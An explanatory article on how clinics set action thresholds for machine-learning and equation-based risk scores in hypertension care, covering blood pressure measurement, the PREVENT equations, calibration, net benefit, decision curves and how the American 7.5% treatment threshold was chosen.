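# Action thresholds for machine-learning risk scores in hypertension care, and what must be settled before deployment

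## Blood pressure, risk scores and the decisions they inform

Hypertension is persistently high blood pressure. (Pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, is a different disease.) Over years, it damages the heart, brain and kidneys, and many people notice no symptoms. According to *Hypertension*, an overview by the World Health Organization (WHO), 1.4 billion people have the condition. WHO figures in *46% of adults with hypertension are unaware that they have the condition*, a post on the HIFA health-information forum, show that nearly half of adults with hypertension do not know they have it and only about 320 million people have it under adequate control.

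A risk score is a model's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that a patient has a stated outcome or will have it within a stated time. A clinic using the score must choose the predicted risk at which it will act, for example by rechecking the patient's blood pressure, phoning the patient or starting a drug. This choice depends at least as much on clinical considerations as on the model. The chosen risk is called the action threshold, and a patient at or above it is flagged.

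### Measuring blood pressure

A reading consists of two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). The systolic pressure is the peak as the heart contracts, and the diastolic pressure is the low point between beats. The current American guideline is the work of Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025), *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults*. It sorts adults by their average office reading:

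| Category | Systolic (mm Hg) | | Diastolic (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | below 120 | and | below 80 |
| Elevated | 120–129 | and | below 80 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 130–139 | or | 80–89 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 140 or more | or | 90 or more |

By this definition, 46.7% of American adults had hypertension in 2017–2020. The cut-offs are conventions, because cardiovascular risk rises continuously with blood pressure. Jones and colleagues describe their categories as a pragmatic interpretation of the evidence.

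Office readings are also noisy. A wrong cuff size or a badly positioned arm changes the result, and pressure varies between visits, so the guideline recommends averaging at least two readings from at least two occasions. Two other methods give many more readings. In home monitoring, the patient uses an automatic cuff over days or weeks. In 24-hour (ambulatory) monitoring, the patient wears a cuff that typically inflates every 15 to 30 minutes by day and every 30 to 60 minutes at night. Both appear to predict cardiovascular events better than office readings do. Jones and colleagues recommend using one or the other to confirm a suspected diagnosis, but they do not recommend cuffless devices such as smartwatches for this purpose. Equivalent values differ by method, with 140/90 in the office corresponding to about 135/85 at home and 130/80 over 24 hours.

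Some people have high blood pressure readings only in the office (white-coat hypertension), and others only outside it (masked hypertension). Masked hypertension carries a cardiovascular risk in the same range as sustained hypertension, while white-coat hypertension carries anywhere from no extra risk to a moderate amount. A model trained only on office readings will learn to classify patients with white-coat hypertension as hypertensive and those with masked hypertension as healthy.

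### Why doctors treat people who feel well

The risk of a cardiovascular event roughly doubles with each additional 20 mm Hg of systolic and 10 mm Hg of diastolic pressure. This estimate comes from observational studies, and proving that lowering the pressure removes the risk requires randomised trials. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 344,716 people from 48 trials with a median follow-up of about four years. Each 5 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%, whatever the starting pressure.

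For one patient, the gain in any given year is small. Among people with no previous cardiovascular disease, the comparison groups had 31.9 major events per 1,000 person-years. Each 5 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure lowered that risk by a relative 9%, or about three fewer events per 1,000 people per year, and nobody can tell afterwards which people benefited. The raw rate in the treated groups was lower than this implies, at 25.9, but that comparison mixes people from different trials, so the 9% is the safer figure.

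The drugs' harms fall on the same people as their benefits, but sooner. *The association between antihypertensive treatment and serious adverse events*, a study of 3.8 million English patients who had not previously taken these drugs, gives a reasonable list of these harms. Its main outcome was a fall that led to hospital admission or death, and it also covered abnormally low blood pressure (hypotension), fainting (syncope), fractures, acute kidney injury, abnormal blood salt levels and gout.

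### Published equations and machine-learning scores

The American guideline recommends a risk score called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs), which is a family of published equations. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, fitted the equations to the records of 3.3 million American adults and tested them on another 3.3 million. All were aged 30 to 79 and had no known cardiovascular disease. PREVENT uses information that a general practice already records: age, sex, systolic pressure, total and HDL cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the patient takes blood pressure drugs or a statin. It estimates the chance of a first cardiovascular event, including heart failure, within 10 years, and for people under 60 it also estimates the chance within 30 years.

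Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, ran hypothetical patients through the equations. With every other risk factor at the population average, a woman's 10-year risk rises from 0.3% at age 30 to 17.4% at age 79, and a man's from 0.7% to 22.8%. Blood pressure has a smaller effect. Raising a 50-year-old woman's systolic pressure from 90 to 200 mm Hg increases her risk from 1.4% to 8.2%, which is still below the 10% that an average man reaches at about age 67. No doctor would ignore a systolic pressure of 200, so a cardiovascular risk score cannot replace the blood pressure reading.

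PREVENT and a machine-learning score both learn from past patients, but they differ mainly in who decides the shape of the formula. Khan and colleagues chose PREVENT's predictors and the form of its equation in advance, and the data supplied the weights. Anyone can look up the base equation's 19 coefficients and redo the calculation. Gradient boosting, a typical machine-learning method, builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. The resulting model can include curves and interactions between predictors that nobody specified. It can also use hundreds of fields from a patient's record, including the timing of old readings and missed appointments, and nobody can redo its calculation by hand. Its output often looks like a percentage, but a clinic has to check whether it can be read as a probability.

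Risk scores can also differ in the outcome they predict. Guimarães, Keller and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence–Derived Risk Prediction*, built a machine-learning score from office and 24-hour readings to predict death from cardiovascular disease. PREVENT also counts nonfatal cardiovascular events, so a 5% risk on one score is not equivalent to a 5% risk on the other.

Some scores described as risk scores estimate existing damage rather than the chance of a future event. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford published HyperScore, which combines heart and brain scans, blood tests and hundreds of other measures to estimate how much damage high blood pressure has done across several organs. They developed it on more than 27,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and tested it on about 5,500 Americans. People with higher scores were more likely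 to have cardiovascular problems later. But the score measures closeness to a diseased state on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of an event. Before a clinic could set an action threshold, someone would have to link the score's values to outcomes over a stated period. Few clinics could provide the brain MRI, although the team hopes that simpler tests such as ECGs may eventually do a similar job. The researchers say the approach is not yet ready for routine care.

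### Six decisions a score may inform

"Use AI for hypertension" could mean at least six things, each with its own outcome and ways of going wrong.

| Decision | Outcome to predict | Action | Harm of acting wrongly | Harm of failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding undiagnosed hypertension | High pressure now, with no diagnosis on record | Repeat reading, then home or 24-hour monitoring | Needless tests and worry | Years of untreated damage |
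| Predicting who will develop it | New hypertension within, say, five years | Lifestyle support, earlier recheck | Effort and worry for someone who would have stayed well | A late diagnosis |
| Starting a drug | First cardiovascular event within 10 years | Prescription | Side effects and daily pills for no gain | A preventable stroke or heart attack |
| Intensifying treatment | Pressure still above goal in the coming months | Higher dose or second drug | Hypotension, fainting, kidney injury | Continuing damage despite "treatment" |
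| Calling patients in | Dangerous pressure or an event before the next planned visit | Phone call, early appointment | An appointment that another patient needed | A patient at high risk stays away |
| Reducing drugs | Serious fall, faint or fracture on treatment | Lower dose or fewer drugs | Pressure rises, and with it the risk of stroke | An injury that a lighter regimen would have avoided |

Undiagnosed hypertension is already present, so a clinic can confirm or rule it out within weeks by measuring blood pressure properly. Even so, nobody has settled what risk score should prompt that measurement. Researchers have tried using prediction models to choose which people with normal office readings should be monitored for masked hypertension, but Jones and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear what rates of false positives and false negatives are acceptable.

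A risk score for future hypertension needs to state the period it covers. A middle-aged American's remaining lifetime risk of developing the condition can be as high as 80 to 90%, so a model with no time limit could flag nearly everyone and be right. The guideline already recommends a healthy diet, exercise and weight control to all adults, so a flag can change how much help a patient gets with these and how soon someone rechecks their blood pressure, but probably not much else.

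PREVENT's official role is in the decision to start a drug, and it affects that decision only for some people with stage 1 hypertension. Whatever the score, the guideline recommends drugs for everyone whose average reading is 140/90 or more, and for people in stage 1 who have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. For the rest of stage 1, the score mostly determines timing. Those with a 10-year risk of 7.5% or more start a drug straight away, and those below 7.5% start only if three to six months of lifestyle change fail to bring their blood pressure under 130/80.

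A patient already taking blood pressure drugs may have high readings in the office but normal ones at home, and adding another drug then risks lowering the pressure too far. Jones and colleagues consider it reasonable to check for this with out-of-office readings unless the office pressure is 160/100 or more. If a model flags patients from office readings alone, the clinic would skip this check unless it made it part of the response to a flag.

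When doctors consider reducing a patient's blood pressure drugs, the outcome to predict is a harm of treatment. The decision also seems to need two scores, one for that harm and one for cardiovascular risk. *Strategies for Identifying Patients for Deprescribing of Blood Pressure Medications*, an evidence review, draws a parallel with blood thinners, for which doctors already weigh a score for stroke against one for bleeding. For blood pressure drugs, the STRATIFY models now estimate the risk of falls, hypotension, fainting and fracture. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* compared the risks from three of these models with cardiovascular risk. Under 1% of patients had a high risk of harm and a low risk of cardiovascular disease, while between 39% and 56% had a low risk of harm and a high risk of cardiovascular disease. Easy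 decisions to stop treatment are therefore rare, at least among people with an indication for it, and the hard decisions are for patients in whom both risks are high.

The French trial RETREAT-FRAIL tested stepwise reduction of blood pressure drugs in 1,048 nursing home residents aged 80 or over who took more than one such drug and had a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg. Reduction did not lower mortality compared with usual care, according to Radcliffe Cardiology's summary, *Reducing Antihypertensives in Frail Elderly*. The trial selected people by age, residence, prescriptions and blood pressure, so it did not test whether a risk score could identify a group that would benefit.

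A single score can inform several of these decisions if each has its own threshold. PREVENT already has a threshold for starting drugs, and Krishnan and colleagues describe a second at 20%, which marks an advanced stage of combined heart, kidney and metabolic disease. An average man reaches the first at about age 63 and the second at about 77. A clinic might reasonably add a third, lower threshold for a phone call, since a needless call is far less serious than a needless prescription. Using one threshold for all three would lead to too many prescriptions or too few calls.

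### Measuring how well a score performs

Suppose a clinic runs a score for undiagnosed hypertension on 1,000 adults, of whom 100 turn out to have it. The figures are invented.

| | Has hypertension | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) |

In an example with 1,000 patients, 100 have the outcome, hypertension. *Recall*, also known as sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome that the model leaves unflagged (720 of 900, also 80%). *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (80 of 260, or 31%). A model with 80% recall and 80% specificity is therefore still wrong about more than two in three of the patients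 it flags, because patients without hypertension far outnumber those with it.

All three figures describe the model at one threshold. If the clinic raises the threshold until the model flags 50 people with hypertension and 45 without, precision rises to 53% and recall drops to 50%, even though the model itself has not changed.

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, regardless of any threshold. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For outcomes that occur over years, researchers use a similar measure, the C-statistic. When Khan and colleagues tested PREVENT on new data, the median C-statistic was 0.794 in women and 0.757 in men.

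*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed risk, so about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk should have the outcome. Halving every prediction from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but makes every percentage too low. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls* reports this problem in the STRATIFY falls model, which, when tested on new patients, separated those who went on to have a serious fall from those who did not but underestimated the risk.

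For an action threshold, calibration can matter more than a small gain in ranking. Khan and colleagues added three optional predictors to PREVENT: a urine test for albumin (a protein that leaks from damaged kidneys), a measure of long-term blood sugar, and a neighbourhood deprivation index. Together they raised the C-statistic, which measures ranking, by no more than 0.005. But among people with a lot of albumin in their urine, the base equations had a calibration slope of 1.39, where 1 is ideal, so observed risk climbed faster than predicted risk. Adding the urine test brought the slope to 1.05.

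## How a threshold follows from benefits and harms

A clinic's decision whether to act on a risk score has four possible outcomes, because the clinic either acts or does not, and the patient either would or would not have had the event. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to use the values of these outcomes to calculate the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit them with the first derivation, which economists and machine-learning researchers later repeated.

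### The basic formula

Let B be the gain from acting on a patient who would have the event, compared with leaving that patient alone. Let H be the loss from acting on a patient who would not have it. If the patient's risk is p, acting brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. The clinic should act when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B)

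The right-hand side is the action threshold. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the clinic has to compare a stroke with a phone call but doesn't have to put an absolute value on either. A 10% threshold corresponds to an H-to-B ratio of 1 to 9, which means that the clinic will accept up to nine needless actions for each useful one. If H and B are equal, which is rare in medicine, the threshold is 50%. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, give the example of antibiotics for a deadly infection, where treating 50 patients unnecessarily might be acceptable to save one. That puts the threshold at 1/51, or about 2%.

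The formula does not depend on the model, so a clinic can work out its threshold before anyone trains one. It probably should, because that makes it harder to choose a threshold that makes the model look good.

The formula assumes that the clinic must either act or leave the patient alone, but often it can measure first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and tests between them, using the result to decide whether to treat.

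Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug has an H to B ratio of 1 to 9, that home monitoring correctly identifies 90% of people with hypertension and 90% of people without it, and that a week of monitoring is a tenth as bad as needless treatment. Monitoring is better than doing nothing when p × 0.9 × B exceeds (1 − p) × 0.1 × H plus the burden of monitoring, which means when the risk is above 2.4%. By the same reasoning, monitoring is better than immediate treatment until the risk reaches 44%. The range is wide because the test is accurate and adds little burden. The American guideline's advice to confirm a suspected diagnosis outside the office in effect implies that most patients fall within this range.

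### When the action is a drug

A blood pressure drug prevents only some of the events that would otherwise happen, and everyone who takes it bears the burden. Let r be the relative risk reduction (the fraction of events that treatment prevents), L the loss from one event, and h the burden of treatment, including side effects. Treatment is worthwhile when

r × risk × L > h, or equivalently when risk > h / (r × L)

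*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derived this version to correct an easy mistake in using the original. Its example is rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, for people who have already had a clot in a vein or lung. In a trial, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% on the drug, so r was 81%, and the drug caused bleeding in about 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.8% divided by 0.81, or 5.9%. If an analyst instead treats the new clot as the "disease" in the original formula and also multiplies the benefit of treatment by the 7.1% chance of a clot, the risk of a clot is counted twice and the threshold comes out at an absurd 83%.

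The two formulas agree if B is defined as the benefit minus the drug's harm. A patient who would have had the event gains r × L on average from the drug but still bears h, so B is r × L − h, and H is h. Putting these into H / (H + B) gives h / (r × L) again.

A patient at the American hypertension guideline's cut-off has a 10-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. If the relative risk reduction r is 25%, treatment lowers that risk by 1.875 percentage points. The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people who must take the drug for a stated time to prevent one event. For this patient's risk level it is 1 divided by 0.01875, or about 53 over ten years. At a risk of 10%, the reduction is 2.5 points and the NNT is 40.

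The NNT at the threshold also shows what the threshold assumes. Anyone who would treat at 7.5% and no lower, and who believes that r is 25%, is accepting that ten years of treatment is about 1/53 as bad as a cardiovascular event. (The ratio of H to B is only about 1 to 12, because the drug helps just a quarter of the people who would have had an event.)

Whether 25% is a reasonable figure for r depends on how far blood pressure falls. Adler and colleagues found that the relative benefit was proportional to the size of the reduction, with a 9% cut in risk, or a hazard ratio of 0.91, per 5 mm Hg. A hazard ratio compares the rates of events in two groups, and at these risks 1 minus the hazard ratio is close enough to r. If each further 5 mm Hg multiplies the risk by 0.91 again, reaching 25% takes a fall of about 15 mm Hg, whereas the average difference between the groups in those trials was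 6.3 mm Hg.

The effect may also change over time. In *A meta-analysis of the long-term effects of antihypertensive therapy*, Yang, Bidel and colleagues (2026) pooled individual records from 51 trials with 358,642 participants. They found that the relative benefit of treatment does not build up over the years, whereas the relative benefit of statins seems to. The hazard ratio per 5 mm Hg was 0.88 in the first year and 0.94 after five years, although the later estimate is compatible with no effect.

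The table applies these estimates to the same patient. Its last column gives the risk at which the benefit of treatment equals its burden, with that burden fixed at 1/53 of an event.

| Assumption | r | NNT at 7.5% risk | NNT at 10% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 25% | 53 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 10 mm Hg fall, first-year effect (Yang and colleagues) | 23% | 59 | 44 | 8.3% |
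| 10 mm Hg fall, average trial effect (Adler and colleagues) | 17% | 78 | 58 | 10.9% |
| 10 mm Hg fall, effect after five years (Yang and colleagues) | 12% | 115 | 86 | 16.1% |
| 5 mm Hg fall, average trial effect (Adler and colleagues) | 9% | 148 | 111 | 20.8% |

The break-even risk nearly triples from the top row to the bottom row, with no change in anybody's values. I would treat the 16.1% with some caution, since some of the fading may come from people who stopped taking their tablets.

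In the 12 trials that recorded adherence, people who took at least 80% of their medication had a hazard ratio of 0.84 after five years, about the same as in their first year. Nearly half of the participants in Yang and colleagues' analysis already had cardiovascular disease, whereas a 10-year risk score is for people who do not. No row accounts for the additional drugs usually needed to achieve a 15 mm Hg fall rather than a 5 mm Hg fall, which raise h as well as r. The calculation also gives every patient the same r, although the benefit may vary between them.

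### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a clinic has a threshold, it can ask whether a particular score helps at that threshold. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the usual method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It rests on a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) equals H divided by B, so at a threshold of 10% each false positive offsets one ninth of a true positive. The idea is much older than its name, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, traces it to the philosopher C. S. Peirce's measure of how useful predictions are.

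Suppose the lower cut-off in the invented clinic of 1,000 adults (80 true positives, 180 false positives) is a predicted risk of 10%. Net benefit is then 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060, equivalent to finding 60 of the 100 cases with no false alarms. Flagging everybody would give 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, the same as flagging nobody.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Flagging nobody gives a flat line at zero. Flagging everybody gives a line that starts at the prevalence (here 0.10), crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, and then drops steeply. The score has its own curve, and the best of the three policies is the one with the highest line at the clinic's threshold. Other rules can be added to the plot. For hypertension, the obvious one is the clinic's current practice, such as recalling everyone whose last reading was high. A score may have a higher net benefit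 than flagging everybody or nobody but a lower one than current practice.

Each threshold along the horizontal axis assumes a different weighing of harms, so curves can be meaningfully compared only at the same threshold. A peak in the curve is therefore not a reason to adopt that threshold.

Decision curves are most useful when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can choose between them by comparing net benefit at the urologist's own threshold, which reflects both discrimination and calibration, since neither is enough alone. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, go further by training a points-based score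 to maximise net benefit directly over a range of thresholds chosen in advance.

### Two conditions a useful score must meet

*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that comparing net benefit with treat-all and with treat-none reduces to event rates that a clinic can count.

Let s be the share of patients whom the score flags. True positives are then s × precision of all patients, and false positives are s × (1 − precision). Substituting these into the formula gives

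net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (precision − t)

Since s/(1 − t) is positive, the score beats flagging nobody only if its precision exceeds the threshold. Similar algebra gives the advantage over flagging everybody:

(1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − event rate among unflagged patients)

So the score beats flagging everybody only if the event rate among the patients it leaves unflagged is below the threshold.

The invented clinic passes both tests at 10%. Its precision is 31%, and 20 of its 740 unflagged patients, or 2.7%, have hypertension.

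Whether a score's precision is high enough depends on the threshold for the action. If a clinic's threshold for a phone call is 5%, a score with a precision of 8% is better than calling nobody, even though 92 of every 100 calls are needless. A precision of 31% would be too low for an action with a threshold of 40%. Hoessly suggests plotting precision against the threshold next to the decision curve. Decision curves tend to bunch together near zero at high thresholds, and the precision plot makes it easier to see whether a score's precision still exceeds the threshold.

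### What the default cut-offs assume

Every cut-off implies some ratio of H to B, but developers often choose a cut-off without mentioning harms.

The most common default threshold is 0.5, which treats a needless action as being as bad as a missed one. Dominitz and Manski call it a convention without a clear principle behind it, except where the two losses are equal and the model is correct. For cardiovascular risk it would be close to useless, because even an average man of 79 scores below 0.25 on PREVENT, so nearly everyone would go untreated.

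Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and many studies report the cut-off that maximises it. Its hidden assumption takes a little algebra to find. If π is the prevalence, dividing net benefit by π gives

sensitivity − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t)

This equals Youden's index exactly when t = π, so maximising the index amounts to setting the action threshold at the prevalence. In a clinic where 10% of patients have undiagnosed hypertension, this implies an H to B ratio of 1 to 9. In a clinic where 30% have it, the implied ratio is 3 to 7, even though an unnecessary home-monitoring kit is no more inconvenient for patients there. Chi and Birbil cite the more general rule that the best point on the ROC curve is where the curve's slope equals a value determined by both the prevalence and the threshold. Maximising Youden's index always selects the point where the slope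 is 1.

The F1 score, popular in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged patients and the number of patients with the outcome. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. For a well-calibrated model, the best cut-off is therefore half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is 0.4, the implied threshold is 20%. If a better model raises the best F1 to 0.8, the implied threshold rises to 40%, even though improving the model does not make needless treatment more harmful.

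Suppose the invented clinic's higher cut-off, which gives 50 true positives and 45 false positives, is a predicted risk of 30%.

| Measure | Cut-off at 10% | Cut-off at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | **0.60** | 0.45 |
| F1 score | 0.44 | **0.51** |
| Net benefit if H to B is 1 to 9 | **0.060** | 0.045 |
| Net benefit if H to B is 3 to 7 | 0.003 | **0.031** |

Youden's index is higher at the 10% cut-off, and F1 is higher at the 30% cut-off. More statistics can't determine which cut-off is right. Lowering the cut-off from 30% to 10% flags another 165 people, of whom 30 (18%) have hypertension. The clinic should flag them if its action threshold is below 18%, and that threshold depends on how bad it considers needless monitoring to be.

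Official cut-offs can be just as opaque. American guidance on preventing breast cancer uses a five-year risk threshold of 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation in its documentation for this number or for using it regardless of a woman's age or other illnesses.

### Choosing a threshold when the model may be wrong

The formulas so far assume that the predicted risk is the true risk. Dominitz and Manski ask what happens to the choice of threshold when it may not be. They measure performance by regret, which is the welfare lost compared with what a clinician who knew the true risks would have achieved. If the prediction and the true risk fall on the same side of the correct threshold, regret is zero, however inaccurate the prediction. If they fall on opposite sides, regret is the distance between the true risk and the threshold. A cautious planner picks the model and threshold with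 the smallest maximum regret, meaning the smallest loss in the worst case considered possible. (Regret here is a calculated loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues also discuss theories in which doctors act to avoid the feeling of regret, and there is some evidence that these describe doctors' behaviour better than expected utility does.)

With unlimited data, a correct model and the correct thresholds, maximum regret is zero whatever the harms and benefits are. One team can then build the model and another can choose the threshold. Dividing the work this way can fail when the model is wrong, or when one threshold has to be used for patients with different treatment burdens.

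Dominitz and Manski tested the effect of using a single threshold by simulating four equally common groups of patients whose correct thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. A planner with no data, who chose the safer option for each group, had a maximum regret of 0.20. A planner who knew every group's true risk but had to use a single threshold did worse, at 0.28, even with the best such threshold. A logistic model with a single threshold had a maximum regret of 0.43.

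These are worst cases, and the thresholds span a far wider range than any hypertension clinic is likely to need. The simulation also allowed any pattern of risk across the groups, whereas doctors already know that cardiovascular risk rises with age and blood pressure. When Dominitz and Manski required that risk not fall from one group to the next, the logistic model's maximum regret dropped to 0.14 with a single threshold and to 0.04 with a separate threshold for each group. Adjusting those thresholds further to compensate for the model's errors brought no improvement. For hypertension, the more useful lesson is probably to vary the threshold with the burden of treatment. A frail 85-year-old who is prone to falls has a larger h than a healthy 55-year-old, and therefore a higher threshold under the drug formula.

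### Objections to net benefit

The most common objection, which appears in the radiotherapy study that mentions Peirce, is that the benefit of a true positive and the harm of a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Defenders can answer that net benefit needs only the ratio of the two, and that a decision curve covers a range of ratios, so people who disagree about harms may still agree about the model. The default cut-offs also imply a ratio, even when nobody states one. But the objection has some force, and Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when nobody has tied the threshold to the real harms and benefits of the action.

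Liu and colleagues object that a decision curve assumes a fixed prevalence, although it varies between clinics and even within one. Their alternative, the Applicability Area, adds up the range of prevalences over which a model is useful at each cut-off. Among 40 models in a diabetes dataset, the one with the largest Applicability Area ranked 23rd by AUROC. The measure could help a developer selling one model to many clinics. A single clinic is probably better off drawing a decision curve from its own patients, because the Applicability Area counts a tiny gain the same as a large one.

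Liu and colleagues also include the burden of the test itself, which the basic net benefit formula leaves out. A score that runs on existing records adds no burden for the patient, but one that needs a urine sample or a brain scan must provide enough benefit to justify the test. An analyst can subtract this burden from the score's net benefit before comparing the score with the alternatives.

Two scores with the same net benefit can also create different workloads. At a threshold of 10%, a score with 65 true positives and 45 false positives per 1,000 patients has the same net benefit, 0.060, as one with 80 true positives and 180 false positives. The first flags 110 patients and the second flags 260. If the weight on a false positive already includes staff time, the clinic should be indifferent between the two scores, but a clinic with room for only 150 appointments will not be indifferent,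 because it cannot see all 260 patients.

A model that is beneficial on average can also harm particular groups. Hoessly constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women with a threshold of 50%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for 40 women whose true risk is 90% and 10 men whose true risk is 40%. It predicts a risk of 20% for 40 men whose true risk is 10% and 10 women whose true risk is 60%. Overall, the predictions are perfectly calibrated and the model beats both default policies, but it does worse than treating nobody among men and worse than treating everybody among women. The remedy is to check both conditions separately in each group, which takes more data because event rates in small groups are noisy. Hoessly recommends showing confidence bands on decision curves for the same reason.

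None of these replies supplies the ratio. Rousson and Zumbrunn, in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, describe it as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' blood thinner example, the threshold ranges from 0.3% to 5.9% across the weights that patients have given to bleeding.

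## Who decides how benefits and harms are weighed

The ratio of harm to benefit is a judgement. For starting blood pressure drugs, a guideline panel first chooses the ratio. Doctors then follow it or use their own without saying so, and patients decide whether to take the tablets. These groups can differ by a factor of two or three in how much benefit they want from a drug, and people within each group also disagree widely.

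### How the American threshold became 7.5%

The 2017 American guideline recommended drugs for stage 1 hypertension when a patient's 10-year risk reached 10% on the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), an older score for heart attack and stroke. The 2025 guideline replaced the PCE with PREVENT, so its panel needed a new threshold and chose 7.5%. *Top Things to Know* (Eaton, 2025), a summary for the American Heart Association, gives three reasons for this choice: the threshold fits the entry criteria of trials such as SPRINT, it is equivalent to the cut-offs used with earlier scores, and population-level evidence supports a net clinical benefit.

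SPRINT was a large American trial that compared a systolic goal below 120 mm Hg with one below 140. Patients could qualify with a 10-year risk of at least 15% on the Framingham Risk Score, another older score. According to Radcliffe Cardiology's *New BP Guideline Adopts PREVENT Risk Assessment*, 15% on Framingham, 10% on the PCE and 7.5% on PREVENT are roughly the same threshold. The numbers differ partly because PREVENT includes heart failure, unlike the PCE.

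To match the cut-offs of two risk scores, an analyst calculates both scores for a representative sample of adults and picks the new cut-off that leaves about the same share of people above it as the old one. Guideline Central (2025) reports that the panel compared the population's predicted risks in this way and also used trial data, including participants' predicted risks, results at different levels of risk and average event rates.

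In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues applied the PCE and PREVENT to 7,765 participants in a national survey, using a version of PREVENT that, like the PCE, leaves out heart failure. The average predicted risk was 9.0% with the PCE and 4.6% with PREVENT. If the 10% cut-off had stayed the same under PREVENT, 2.62 million fewer American adults would have been taking blood pressure drugs or advised to start them, and the researchers projected 31,600 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The drop for statins was much larger, at 14.3 million people, because most people who qualify for a blood pressure drug do so on blood pressure alone.

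The panel chose the 7.5% cut-off, which did not follow from PREVENT itself. In a study of 1,703 adults with stage 1 hypertension, which Today's Dietitian reported in 2024, researchers counted a PREVENT risk of 15% or more as high, twice the cut-off the panel chose a year later.

The panel's choice barely changed the share of Americans who qualify for blood pressure drugs. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Thresholds*, estimate that 36.4% of Americans aged 30 to 79 qualified under the 2017 rules and 36.6% under the 2025 rules. The American Heart Association's *The PREVENT equations can improve, personalize care for adults with high BP* (2025) cites the similar total in response to earlier fears that fewer people would get treatment. Few people's treatment depends on the score in any case. *Advancing Risk-Based Approaches in Blood Pressure Management*, an editorial, estimates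 that about 23 million Americans need a formal risk assessment and that about 2.5 million of them have a risk above 7.5%.

*2025 hypertension guideline update expands stage 1 treatment eligibility*, an analysis of patient records by the medical record software company Epic, found that eligibility among patients with stage 1 hypertension rose from 57% to 73%. This differs from Metlock and colleagues' result partly because they counted all adults. The two analyses may also have coded the old rules differently. Metlock and colleagues counted diabetes and kidney disease as grounds for treatment under the 2017 rules, while Epic's description of those rules mentions only cardiovascular disease and a risk above 10%.

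Both counts include only people who would start medication immediately under the guideline. They leave out lower-risk patients who would start later because lifestyle changes had failed. The recommendation to treat these patients is new, and *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* lists it among the changes that could materially expand treatment. The similar totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people will be taking medication a year later.

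### What matching preserves

Matching has some value because it preserves the existing treatment policy. About as many people get drugs as before, most of them are the same people, and nobody has to tell millions of patients that last year's advice no longer applies.

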